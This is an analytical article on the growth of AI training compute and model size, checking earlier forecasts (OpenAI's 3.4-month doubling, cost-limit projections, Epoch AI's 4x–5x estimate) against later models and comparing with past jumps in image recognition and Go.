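The explanation is plausible but tentative, as Epoch AI itself says. Epoch AI devised it after seeing the slowdown, and nobody has compared the compute that laboratories used in those years with the compute they could have bought. The Go programs also seem to conflict with it, because DeepMind was already running them on very large numbers of chips in 2017. They may have avoided the limit because self-play is easy to split up, but leaving them out of the fit also removes the clearest exceptions to the explanation.

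### How language models caught up

Language models followed a similar pattern a little later, and the data show more clearly what they were catching up with. Epoch AI began this part of its analysis in June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. Epoch had only 21 compute estimates for notable language models from before that date.

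From then until May 2024, the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year (7.4x to 12.2x), more than twice as fast as that of notable models in general. The training compute of the ten largest language models at each date grew about 10x a year on average, but its growth slowed around June 2020 (interval April 2019 to December 2021) to about 5.0x a year (3.1x to 7.3x). Allowing for this change of slope lowered the BIC from 151.2 to 136.3.

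Growth in language models' training compute likely slowed because they caught up with the largest AI systems in other fields. In 2017 they used far less compute than those systems, and developers could enlarge them very quickly, probably because the necessary chips, clusters and budgets already existed. The gap between language models and the frontier shrank by at least half every year until it closed around mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. From then on, a record-setting language model had to be one of the largest models of any kind, and its developer had to obtain more compute than almost anyone had used before. Growth then fell to roughly the pace of the frontier as a whole.

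If this account is right, compute growth should have slowed only for the largest language models, because smaller ones still had room to grow. The trend for notable language models as a whole is consistent with this. A single exponential fits it better than a curve with a change of slope, with a BIC about 10 points lower. Someone looking only at this wider group would have seen compute grow nearly 10x a year, with no sign of a slowdown. Starting from GPT-3, four years of growth at 10x a year would have produced a model with 16 times as much compute as four years at 5x.

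The 5x figure is less certain than the slowdown itself. A curve that allows a jump fits about equally well and puts growth after 2020 at 6.7x, and Epoch AI accepts that anything up to 7x is consistent with the evidence. Agreement with the overall frontier is not independent confirmation either, because the largest language models have made up much of that frontier since 2020.

A company's estimated growth rate depends on which of its models are counted. The training compute of the largest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta grew by 5.3x, 4.9x and 7.1x a year respectively, over periods that begin between 2012 and 2017. Counting only OpenAI's flagship GPT models raises its rate to 10.9x, with an interval of 4x to 63x. That series has just five models and starts with a very small one, so it includes the whole catch-up.

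### Model size, a trend that did not last

Growth in the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, once looked like as solid a trend as growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a 2021 study of 139 systems, found no break in model size around 2012, when deep learning became popular, but did find one for language models between 2016 and 2018. Their size went from doubling about every 18 months to doubling every 4 to 8 months. These were rough estimates by eye, and the article elsewhere gives the later doubling time as 3 to 5 months. Annual growth after the break could therefore have been anywhere from just under 3x to 16x.

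A year later, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with 238 models in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*. They dated the change to mid-2018 and estimated that the doubling time across all fields fell from 39 months to 4.2 months. They suggested that the change came later than in the compute series because interest had shifted towards language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use.

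Villalobos and colleagues also noticed that very few models had between 20 billion and 70 billion parameters. When they fitted the models on each side of this gap separately, the smaller ones doubled in size every 8 months, while the 27 larger ones showed no growth. They warned that dividing such a small sample risked overfitting. But the choice of fit mattered for forecasts, because the single line implied that the largest models would keep growing about sevenfold a year, while the separate fits implied that their growth had already stopped.

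The second reading was much more accurate. GPT-3 had been ten times larger than any earlier language model, and many developers then built models of a similar size. Some of the biggest early models also used a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token, so a model can have many parameters but use relatively little compute.

In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla result gave developers another reason to stop enlarging their models. Developers can spend additional compute on parameters or training tokens, and an influential 2020 analysis had recommended putting most of it into parameters. Chinchilla showed that this left models short of data. CSET's *Scaling AI Cost and Performance of AI at the Leading Edge* describes how Chinchilla performed better with only 70 billion parameters by training on more text, when the largest models that used all their parameters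 for every token had more than 500 billion.

The sharpest reversal was in parameter counts, after GPT-4. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) reports that OpenAI's models grew about 1,500-fold in two years, from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3. GPT-4, at an estimated 1.8 trillion, was another ten times larger, but that step took two years and nine months, so growth had already slowed to about 2.3x a year. At that rate, the leading models of December 2024 would have had about 8 trillion parameters. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, 20 to 40 times fewer.

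Neither developer had published these sizes. Erdil estimated them from prices and speeds, since smaller models are cheaper and faster to run. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which it served at 100 to 150 tokens a second. Using a cost model for running such systems, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He thought this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, which would not change the conclusion that models had shrunk.

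Demand was one of the main causes. After ChatGPT became popular, developers had to pay for answering a vast number of questions, and a smaller model trained on more than the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data is cheaper to use. Developers also learned to train small models to imitate large ones, a method called distillation. Longer reasoning made a low cost per token more important, because the model writes many tokens before answering.

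Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, partly because the move to Chinchilla's rule could happen only once, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. At least one developer has since moved toward larger models. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Elon Musk's statements that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were built on a base of 3 trillion parameters and that models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion were in training in April 2026. Grok 5 had still not come out in early December. The research firm Omdia estimates that frontier models have grown in size by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold in the previous two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026).

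Training compute kept growing throughout this period because developers could use it to train on more data instead of adding parameters. The break in model size was real and large, but it reflected one particular way of using compute and ended when developers found a better one.

### Training compute by late 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total among the five largest models. The interval had narrowed to 4x to 6x, from 3x to 7x in May 2024. The groups differ slightly, since the older estimate used the ten largest models, but the first estimate of growth after the 2020 slowdown has so far held up well.

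The trend over the last year or two is less certain. As of September 2026, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,700 times its estimate for GPT-3 and implies growth of 4.3x a year between the two. But Epoch AI knew of no larger run in the 14 months after Grok 4's release in July 2025, when growth of 5x a year would have raised the record more than sixfold. Records rise unevenly, and AlphaGo Zero's lasted for years while compute in general kept growing. Developers may also have finished larger runs without disclosing enough to estimate their compute.

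Some leading models have used less training compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes GPT-5's smaller final run to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale up post-training. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the smaller run did not mean the company had less compute.

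Nearly all of these recent figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI infers some of them from benchmark scores, and these will be too high if the developer's methods are unusually efficient. The overestimate may be substantial, since Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

### More chips, longer runs and faster hardware

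Developers have increased training compute since 2018 in three main ways, and Epoch AI has estimated how much each contributed, using models with published or estimated hardware details.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | 27% |

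The shares are on a log scale because the three rates multiply. The product of the rates is 3.6x a year, slightly below the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group, because many models lack one or more of the figures. Developers may also have made better use of their chips, but Epoch AI left this factor out because it had utilization estimates for only 22 models.

Together, more chips and longer runs have made chip-hours grow about 2.6x a year. When Cottier and colleagues priced frontier training runs at cloud rental rates, they found that costs had also grown 2.6x a year since 2016. Their preferred measure, based on hardware prices, gives 2.4x a year, and on that trend the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The two studies aren't fully independent because they draw on the same database, but both indicate that most of the growth has come from using more hardware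 for longer.

Of the three sources of growth, the length of runs has the clearest limit. A developer who starts a long run commits to the methods and chips available at the start. By waiting, it could use better ones. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms make a given amount of compute go 3 times as far each year, and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 1.35x. Together, a year's delay is worth a factor of about 4.05. For a run that has to finish by a fixed date, the useful training done in L years is then proportional to

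L × 4.05^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1/ln(4.05), or about 0.715 years, which gives Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months. A longer training run would do better to start later. The interval is wide, at 6 to 14 months, mainly because the speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithmic progress is 6x a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the same calculation gives less than six months.

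The training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. On that trend, it would reach the limit in May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run across several data centres.

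They have been acquiring chips quickly enough to make this possible for a while. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly 4x a year. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of its fleet, and Epoch AI converted that into an equivalent number of H100 chips. The total also includes compute for experiments and answering users' questions, so it is an upper limit on what OpenAI could have put into a single training run. Spending has kept rising since then. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the annual growth rate at 4x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

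The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly 6x in 2023. The leading developers can outpace this only by taking a larger share of the chips, much as language models could grow faster than the frontier only until they reached it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the top developers still have room to expand their share, but may use a much larger one within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on chip production, which would have to speed up when the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

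## Forecasts made soon after a break, checked against what followed

Several estimates of growth in training compute, published from 2018 to 2022, are now old enough to check as forecasts. This means extending each trend line to a later date and comparing the result with the compute of the largest model known by then. Some of the early estimates predicted too much compute and others too little, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more, in large part because of AlphaGo Zero.

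### What OpenAI predicted in 2018

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez's OpenAI post *AI and compute* (2018), which contains the *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* chart, fitted a line to 15 systems. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. The post originally gave 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quoted the next day.

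Amodei and Hernandez wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, and that it could last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. They did not commit to a date or a number. They expected better specialized chips, and they thought developers could combine several of the new ways to spread work across chips. Spending also seemed to have plenty of room to grow, since the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. But they named cost and the physics of chips as eventual limits, and warned that no one can tell from past trends how long a trend will last.

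Greg Brockman of OpenAI was less cautious, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the growth to continue for five years with existing hardware technology. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) quoted this and called it a bold prediction.

OpenAI repeated the 3.4-month figure in its 2019 addendum. By then AlphaGo Zero's record had stood for two years, but the addendum added only systems from before 2012, so the new data could not show whether the trend was continuing.

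### How far off the 3.4-month line was

AlphaGo Zero came out in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, 31 months later. At 3.4 months per doubling, compute should have doubled about nine times, or grown roughly 550-fold. It grew about 1.5-fold, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite, though other estimates put the growth closer to twofold. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about 300.

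This comparison is unfair to OpenAI because it starts from a system that was already far above the fitted line. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) puts the line's value on the day of GPT-3's release at 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, so the line was too high by a factor of 5.5.

The two scores are consistent. Extending the line back 31 months from GPT-3's release gives about 36 petaFLOPS-days for October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 at that point by Carey's figure, about 50 times as much. The choice of starting point therefore accounts for a factor of about 50 in the 300-fold miss, and the line itself accounts for only the remaining factor of five or six.

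Even so, the factor of 5.5 understates the error, because GPT-3 was among the largest systems of its time, while a fitted line runs through the middle of its data. The error also grew over time. In the table below, the line's first two values come from Lohn and Musser, and the others extend it at 3.4 months per doubling.

| Date | 3.4-month line (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) | Line too high by |
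|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | GPT-3, 3 × 10²³ | 5.5x |
| End of 2021 | 9 × 10²⁵ | about 10²⁴ | 90x |
| March 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ | 80x |
| December 2023 | 10²⁸ | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵ | 190x |
| July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁹ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,000x |

(The 10²⁴ figure is the early-2022 endpoint of Sevilla and colleagues' line through record-setting systems.) Brockman's five-year period ended in 2023, when the largest known models used about a hundredth of the compute that the trend implied.

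### Why the estimate was too fast

The choice of period affected OpenAI's estimate more than its small sample did. Sevilla and colleagues had 31 systems, twice as many as OpenAI, for the same period of September 2012 to December 2017, and found nearly the same doubling time, 3.7 months. Extending the period to February 2022 raised it to 5.7 months.

The difference fits either account that Sevilla and colleagues considered: a single trend that slowed after 2017, or two trends that OpenAI had mixed together. Their doubling times, in months with 95% intervals, are as follows.

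| Systems | Up to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) |
| Large-scale, from September 2015 | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) | 10.7 (7.8–27.2) |

If all systems follow a single trend, annual growth fell from about 9.5x to 6.3x. If large-scale systems follow a separate trend, regular-scale systems kept almost the same pace throughout, and OpenAI's trend line was too steep because it ended with a cluster of exceptionally large systems. Removing the seven large-scale systems from the earlier period lengthens that period's doubling time from 3.7 months to 4.5.

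Neither reading is complete. In every row of the table, the fitted growth rate is lower for the whole period than for either part, which is only possible if the fitted line drops where the parts meet. For all systems, the line ends at 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017 and the next one starts 20 times lower, at 5 × 10¹⁹. For large-scale systems, the drop is 30-fold. These drops come from a few huge systems in 2017 rather than a real fall in compute. Those systems pulled up the end of the earlier line, which made growth before then look faster than it was.

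This is the problem of a level shift inside a fitted window, made worse because the window closed soon after the jump. OpenAI could not have known in May 2018 how unusual AlphaGo Zero would turn out to be, but an uncertainty interval would have helped. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 2.8 to 6.2 months for OpenAI's period, which corresponds to annual growth of 3.8x to about 20x. Later data support a rate of 4x to 5x a year, near the bottom of that range. Over the 31 months to GPT-3, the same range would have allowed growth of 32-fold to about 2,000-fold.

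### The stall that came to an end

Lyzhov made the opposite mistake in 2021, or at least encouraged others to make it. He added seven later models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled at about the time OpenAI published its post. Sevilla and colleagues summarize this as a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, but growth of 1.5x in 31 months would mean a doubling time of more than four years.

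This description of the record was correct, and Lyzhov noticed the end of the 3.4-month trend well before most people, but the description would have failed as a forecast. If the largest model's compute had doubled every two years after GPT-3, which is faster than Lyzhov's data implied, it would have reached about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in March 2023 and 10²⁴ in December 2023. GPT-4 used about 25 times the March figure, and Gemini Ultra used about 50 times the December figure.

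OpenAI's data ended just after AlphaGo Zero and Lyzhov's comparison began with it, so the same outlier made growth look too fast in OpenAI's estimate and too slow in Lyzhov's. A longer baseline avoids most of the problem. Lohn and Musser put GPT-3's compute at 600,000 times AlexNet's. Over the 92 months between the two systems, that implies doubling every 4.8 months, or growth of 5.7x a year. Extrapolating this rate from GPT-3 would have overestimated GPT-4's compute by a factor of two and Gemini Ultra's by about three. Two points are a poor basis for a trend, and we can choose these two knowing that they give a good answer. Still, this method would have been far more accurate than either estimate based on a shorter period.

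The large-scale trend that Sevilla and colleagues proposed in 2022 was also too slow. In their main fit, it reached 8 × 10²³ FLOP in February 2022 and doubled every 9.9 months. Extending it to March 2023 gives 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's compute. By December 2023 it was too low by a factor of about 14. Part of the gap is because the line describes a typical large-scale system and GPT-4 was the largest. The slope was also too low, as we would expect if the Go programs had raised the start of the line.

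### What cost limits could predict

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey forecast the end of the trend by working out when nobody could afford to continue it. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments, at roughly $10 million. If OpenAI's trend continued and computing prices fell at historical rates, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company could spend perhaps $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, and would reach its limit in 5 to 6 years. New hardware that made computing 1,000 times cheaper than expected could extend the trend by another 3 to 4 years, so Carey gave it at most 3.5 to 10 years.

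Carey stressed that these were upper bounds, and they held, but they were of little use for predicting what would happen. The trend had already broken when he wrote, and spending never came close to the limits. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) reports that OpenAI put the cost of GPT-4 at $100 million, a two-hundredth of Carey's limit for a company.

Lohn and Musser, of the Georgetown research centre CSET, repeated the exercise in more detail in January 2022. They priced a petaFLOPS-day on Google's rented chips at about $450, so the model that the trend implied for the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. At constant prices, the cost of a model on the trend would pass the cost of finding the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and US GDP in June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would reach GDP only 11 months later.

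The supply of chips set a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips a year went into data centres. By the end of 2025, a model on the trend line would need every one of them for three years. If the true number were ten times higher, that point would come only a year later. They also noted that coordinating so many chips is difficult. Megatron-Turing NLG was so large that each copy of the model took up 280 GPUs, and its developers ran eight copies at once on different parts of the data.

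They concluded that the trend should break within two to three years at the latest, and that it might already have done so. They were right, and they also expected growth to slow rather than stop abruptly. Yet elsewhere in the paper they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, which their own figures put well below that trend line.

Lohn and Musser's conclusion from the forecast has held up less well. They expected progress to depend less on larger training runs and more on better algorithms and specialized applications. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which used more than 60 times as much compute as GPT-3. Lohn and Musser had shown that growth of more than 10x a year was unaffordable, but this did not rule out growth of 4x or 5x. At the compute price they used, growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 would not make a training run cost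 as much as US GDP until about 2032. Training costs have grown 3.5x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

One of their side calculations came close. They estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with 17.5 trillion parameters would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. The real GPT-4 seems to have needed about half as much compute and money. The match was partly luck, since outside estimates give the real model only about a tenth as many parameters.

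In 2022, Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* instead assumed that compute would keep doubling about every six months for 8 to 18 years, then return to the pace of Moore's law. More than four years later, Epoch AI puts the doubling time for frontier language models at 5.2 months. The two groups had similar data about the past but extrapolated different growth rates, and that difference mattered more than anything either assumed about prices or chips.

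Lohn's 2023 follow-up, which found a slowdown among the largest models, also cited the growing gaps between OpenAI's releases. GPT-2 came about 250 days after GPT-1, GPT-3 about 500 days after GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 1,000 days after GPT-3. If the gap had doubled again, GPT-5 would have arrived in 2028. OpenAI released it in August 2025, fewer than 900 days after GPT-4.

### A check that succeeded, mostly in hindsight

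Epoch AI made the most successful check in May 2024. It started from GPT-3's training compute of 3 × 10²³ FLOP and projected the compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, assuming growth of 4x or 5x a year. The first two rows below show its results. The next two use growth rates of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, which Epoch AI found using only systems from before GPT-3.

| Annual growth from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) |
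|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5x | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.2x (notable models before GPT-3) | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9x (frontier models before GPT-3) | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

At 4x to 5x a year, the line passes within a factor of two of both models, but Epoch AI estimated that rate from data up to May 2024, which included both. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to choose between roughly 3x and 7x a year, which gives a tenfold range for GPT-4 and a 20-fold range for Gemini Ultra. The actual values fall within these ranges, so a cautious forecaster would have been right but not very precise. The frontier trend was the obvious choice for predicting the largest models, and it would have been too high by a factor of about three for GPT-4 and five for Gemini Ultra.

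Even the 2020 version benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI used its 2024 database and its newer definition of the frontier, and it already knew that GPT-3 was a sensible starting point. A forecast of 4x to 5x annual growth that started from AlphaGo Zero instead would have overestimated GPT-4's training compute by a factor of about 20 to 60.

The targets are also uncertain, especially GPT-4's, so the data are too imprecise to confirm agreement within a factor of two. Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM also lie close to the line, which gives the forecast some support.

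Extending the 2024 estimate of 4x to 5x growth a year from GPT-3 to July 2025 gives between 4 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4, released that month, is the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is better evidence for the estimate than the match with GPT-4, because the growth rate was published before Grok 4 existed.

The line has been less accurate since then. Its projection for September 2026 was at least 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about four times the compute of Grok 4, which was still the largest known run. Undisclosed runs may account for some of the gap. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's low compute figures for most of its 2026 models, which suggest that some developers have managed with less. However, a reply to backslashN's post points out that the strongest of those models could still have used more.

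Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the lack of larger pretraining runs as a pause with two temporary causes, the time needed to build data centres and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. In Lyzhov's case, the stall after AlphaGo Zero ended within a few years, which is a reason to take this explanation seriously. But AlphaGo Zero was about 50 times above the trend, so the trend needed time to catch up, whereas Grok 4 was roughly on the trend when it came out. If there has been no larger run since Grok 4, growth at the frontier has fallen behind the 2024 forecast.

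## Earlier jumps in performance and efficiency: image recognition, Go and language

Compute is an input, so compute records can't show whether a sudden gain in capability tends to last. Image recognition and Go both had jumps in performance in the 2010s, and a new architecture let language models achieve much more with the same compute. Image recognition kept improving quickly for several years after its jump. Go programs surpassed the best human players, and games against people soon stopped being a useful measure of progress. Researchers disagree about how much of the apparently steady progress in language modelling came from a few large steps.

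### Image recognition after AlexNet

In the ImageNet contest, held every year from 2010 to 2017, programs labeled photographs using 1,000 categories. The usual score was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of the program's five best guesses was correct. The table gives the winners' error rates among entries trained on the contest's own images.

| Year | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall relative to previous year |
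|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 25% |

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet's result 3 years ahead of the earlier trend when progress is measured by the raw error rate, 4 years ahead by its logarithm and 6 years ahead by its reciprocal. AI Impacts considers the last two measures more plausible, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. But the earlier trend is based on only two contests, too few to show its shape.

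Whether 2012 was a level shift or a slope change also depends on the scale. In percentage points it was both, because the error rate fell by 9.4 points, more than in any later year, but the later falls were still larger than the one in 2011. In relative terms it was mainly a slope change. The error rate fell by 36% in 2012 and by an average of 40% a year over the next three years, so AlexNet's result looks like the first year of a faster trend.

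A forecaster who treated the 36% fall as the new yearly rate would have predicted an error of 4.2% for 2015 and 1.7% for 2017, both close to the actual results. The old rate of decline, about 9% a year, would have given 12.6% and 10.5%. Extrapolating from the newest data worked here, although it failed badly for OpenAI's 3.4-month compute trend. But it worked only for the relative decline, since a forecaster who expected the error to fall by another 9.4 percentage points every year would have predicted an error below zero by 2014.

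The faster pace lasted partly because other teams quickly adopted the new method and improved it. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots contest entries by technique. Only one or two used deep learning in 2012, but almost all did a year later. The same post shows that accuracy in object detection, a related task, started to rise in 2012 or 2013 after years of little change, which is further evidence of a change in slope.

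Networks also had plenty of room to grow. According to *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019), AlexNet had 60 million parameters and labelled 58% of images correctly with a single guess. VGG16, a later network with 138 million parameters, reached 71%. The 2015 contest winner had 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.

The slower falls in the error rate in 2016 and 2017 are harder to interpret. Little error was left to remove, and some of the contest's labels were wrong or debatable, so the rate could no longer fall by as much as it did with AlexNet, even if research was moving as fast as before.

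### Go before and after AlphaGo

The record for Go is much longer. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, uses public games between leading programs and people since 1989. For most of that time, programs needed a head start of several stones, so the site converts each result into an approximate human rank. At the end of 1997, for example, three trainee professionals each gave the leading program, Handtalk, an 11-stone head start. One won and two lost, which puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu, a middling amateur rank.

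Progress after that was uneven. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors hardly helped, because Go programs had no good way to use them. A search method introduced in 2006 changed this because it was easy to split across many processors. Programmers began using deep neural networks in late 2014.

Top professionals could still beat the best programs while giving them a three-stone handicap, according to the University of Alberta's *computer go* notes. AlphaGo then beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017.

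There is no standard estimate of how many years of progress AlphaGo's jump represents. In *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), the head of Google DeepMind writes that AlphaGo beat a world champion a decade before many experts thought possible. This compares the result with experts' expectations, which may have been too pessimistic, rather than with the trend.

A rough estimate from the handicap record puts the best programs before AlphaGo at about 6.5 dan at most, since top professionals rank as 9 dan on computer-go.info's scale and a three-stone handicap is worth 2.5 grades. Programs had therefore gained no more than 11.5 grades in the 18 years since Handtalk's games, or 0.64 a year. At that pace, the remaining 2.5 grades would have taken about four more years.

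AlphaGo looks less surprising against a shorter baseline. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the recent trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. His prediction was only about a year early. Progress then slowed, but sped up again shortly before AlphaGo's first match, when Facebook's program gained two or three grades in a few months with the help of neural networks.

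Hardware explains part of the jump. AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui, while programs at an event in November 2014 had run on two-core laptops. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured the strength of Go programs in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Programs had gained an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s, and using ten times more computing power during play was associated with a gain of 246 points. On those figures, a hundredfold increase in hardware would equal nearly six years of average progress. This is probably an overestimate, because the 246 points include some of the effect of better algorithms over the same period.

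AlphaGo kept improving after it passed the best humans. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 version, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. That corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points, or more than four years of average progress in five months. Thompson and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero at 5,135 and the human champion Shin Jinseo at about 3,800, a gap equal to 16 years of average progress. Ratings this far above any person's have to come from games between programs, which may exaggerate differences in strength.

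It is unclear whether Go also had a lasting change of slope. DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017, and games against humans can't show which of two programs is stronger when humans lose nearly all of them. Efficiency kept improving for a while. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the training compute.

### How often technologies jump

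Chess progressed more smoothly than Go. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the largest departure from trend between 1984 and 2018 was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess programs' strength but only 49% in Go. One likely reason is that chess programs could always use a faster processor to look further ahead, while Go programs first needed a suitable method.

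AI Impacts studied chess and image recognition as part of its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last substantially updated in 2020. It measured each advance by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a quantity has grown by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the advance is 95 years early. AI Impacts looked for advances at least 10 years ahead of trend and classed those at least 100 years ahead as large. The researchers also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure from it to be convincing.

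AI Impacts found at least one jump equal to 10 years or more of progress at the previous rate in 20 of 38 trends. Ten events caused clear jumps of a century or more, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons. Neither image recognition nor chess had a jump of even 10 years. AI Impacts did not complete a case study of Go, so its results omit the most dramatic candidate for a jump in machine learning.

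A threshold of 10 years also misses many changes that matter to forecasters. The average annual increase in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but AI Impacts found no 10-year jump when it treated all the records as one linear trend. The recent acceleration in the ECI would not qualify either, because the 16-point gap that opens in two years is worth less than three years of progress at the old rate.

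The choice of baseline can matter more than the threshold. The steamship *Great Eastern*, built in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already accelerating.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives some reason to expect fast progress after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends it examined had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. So most of the 20 trends with jumps also changed pace, compared with at most one of the other 18. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the association may be an artefact, because the first point on a steeper line can look like a jump when data points are years apart.

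Progress has sped up after some jumps and stalled after others. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin per year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin per year afterwards. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but it was a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

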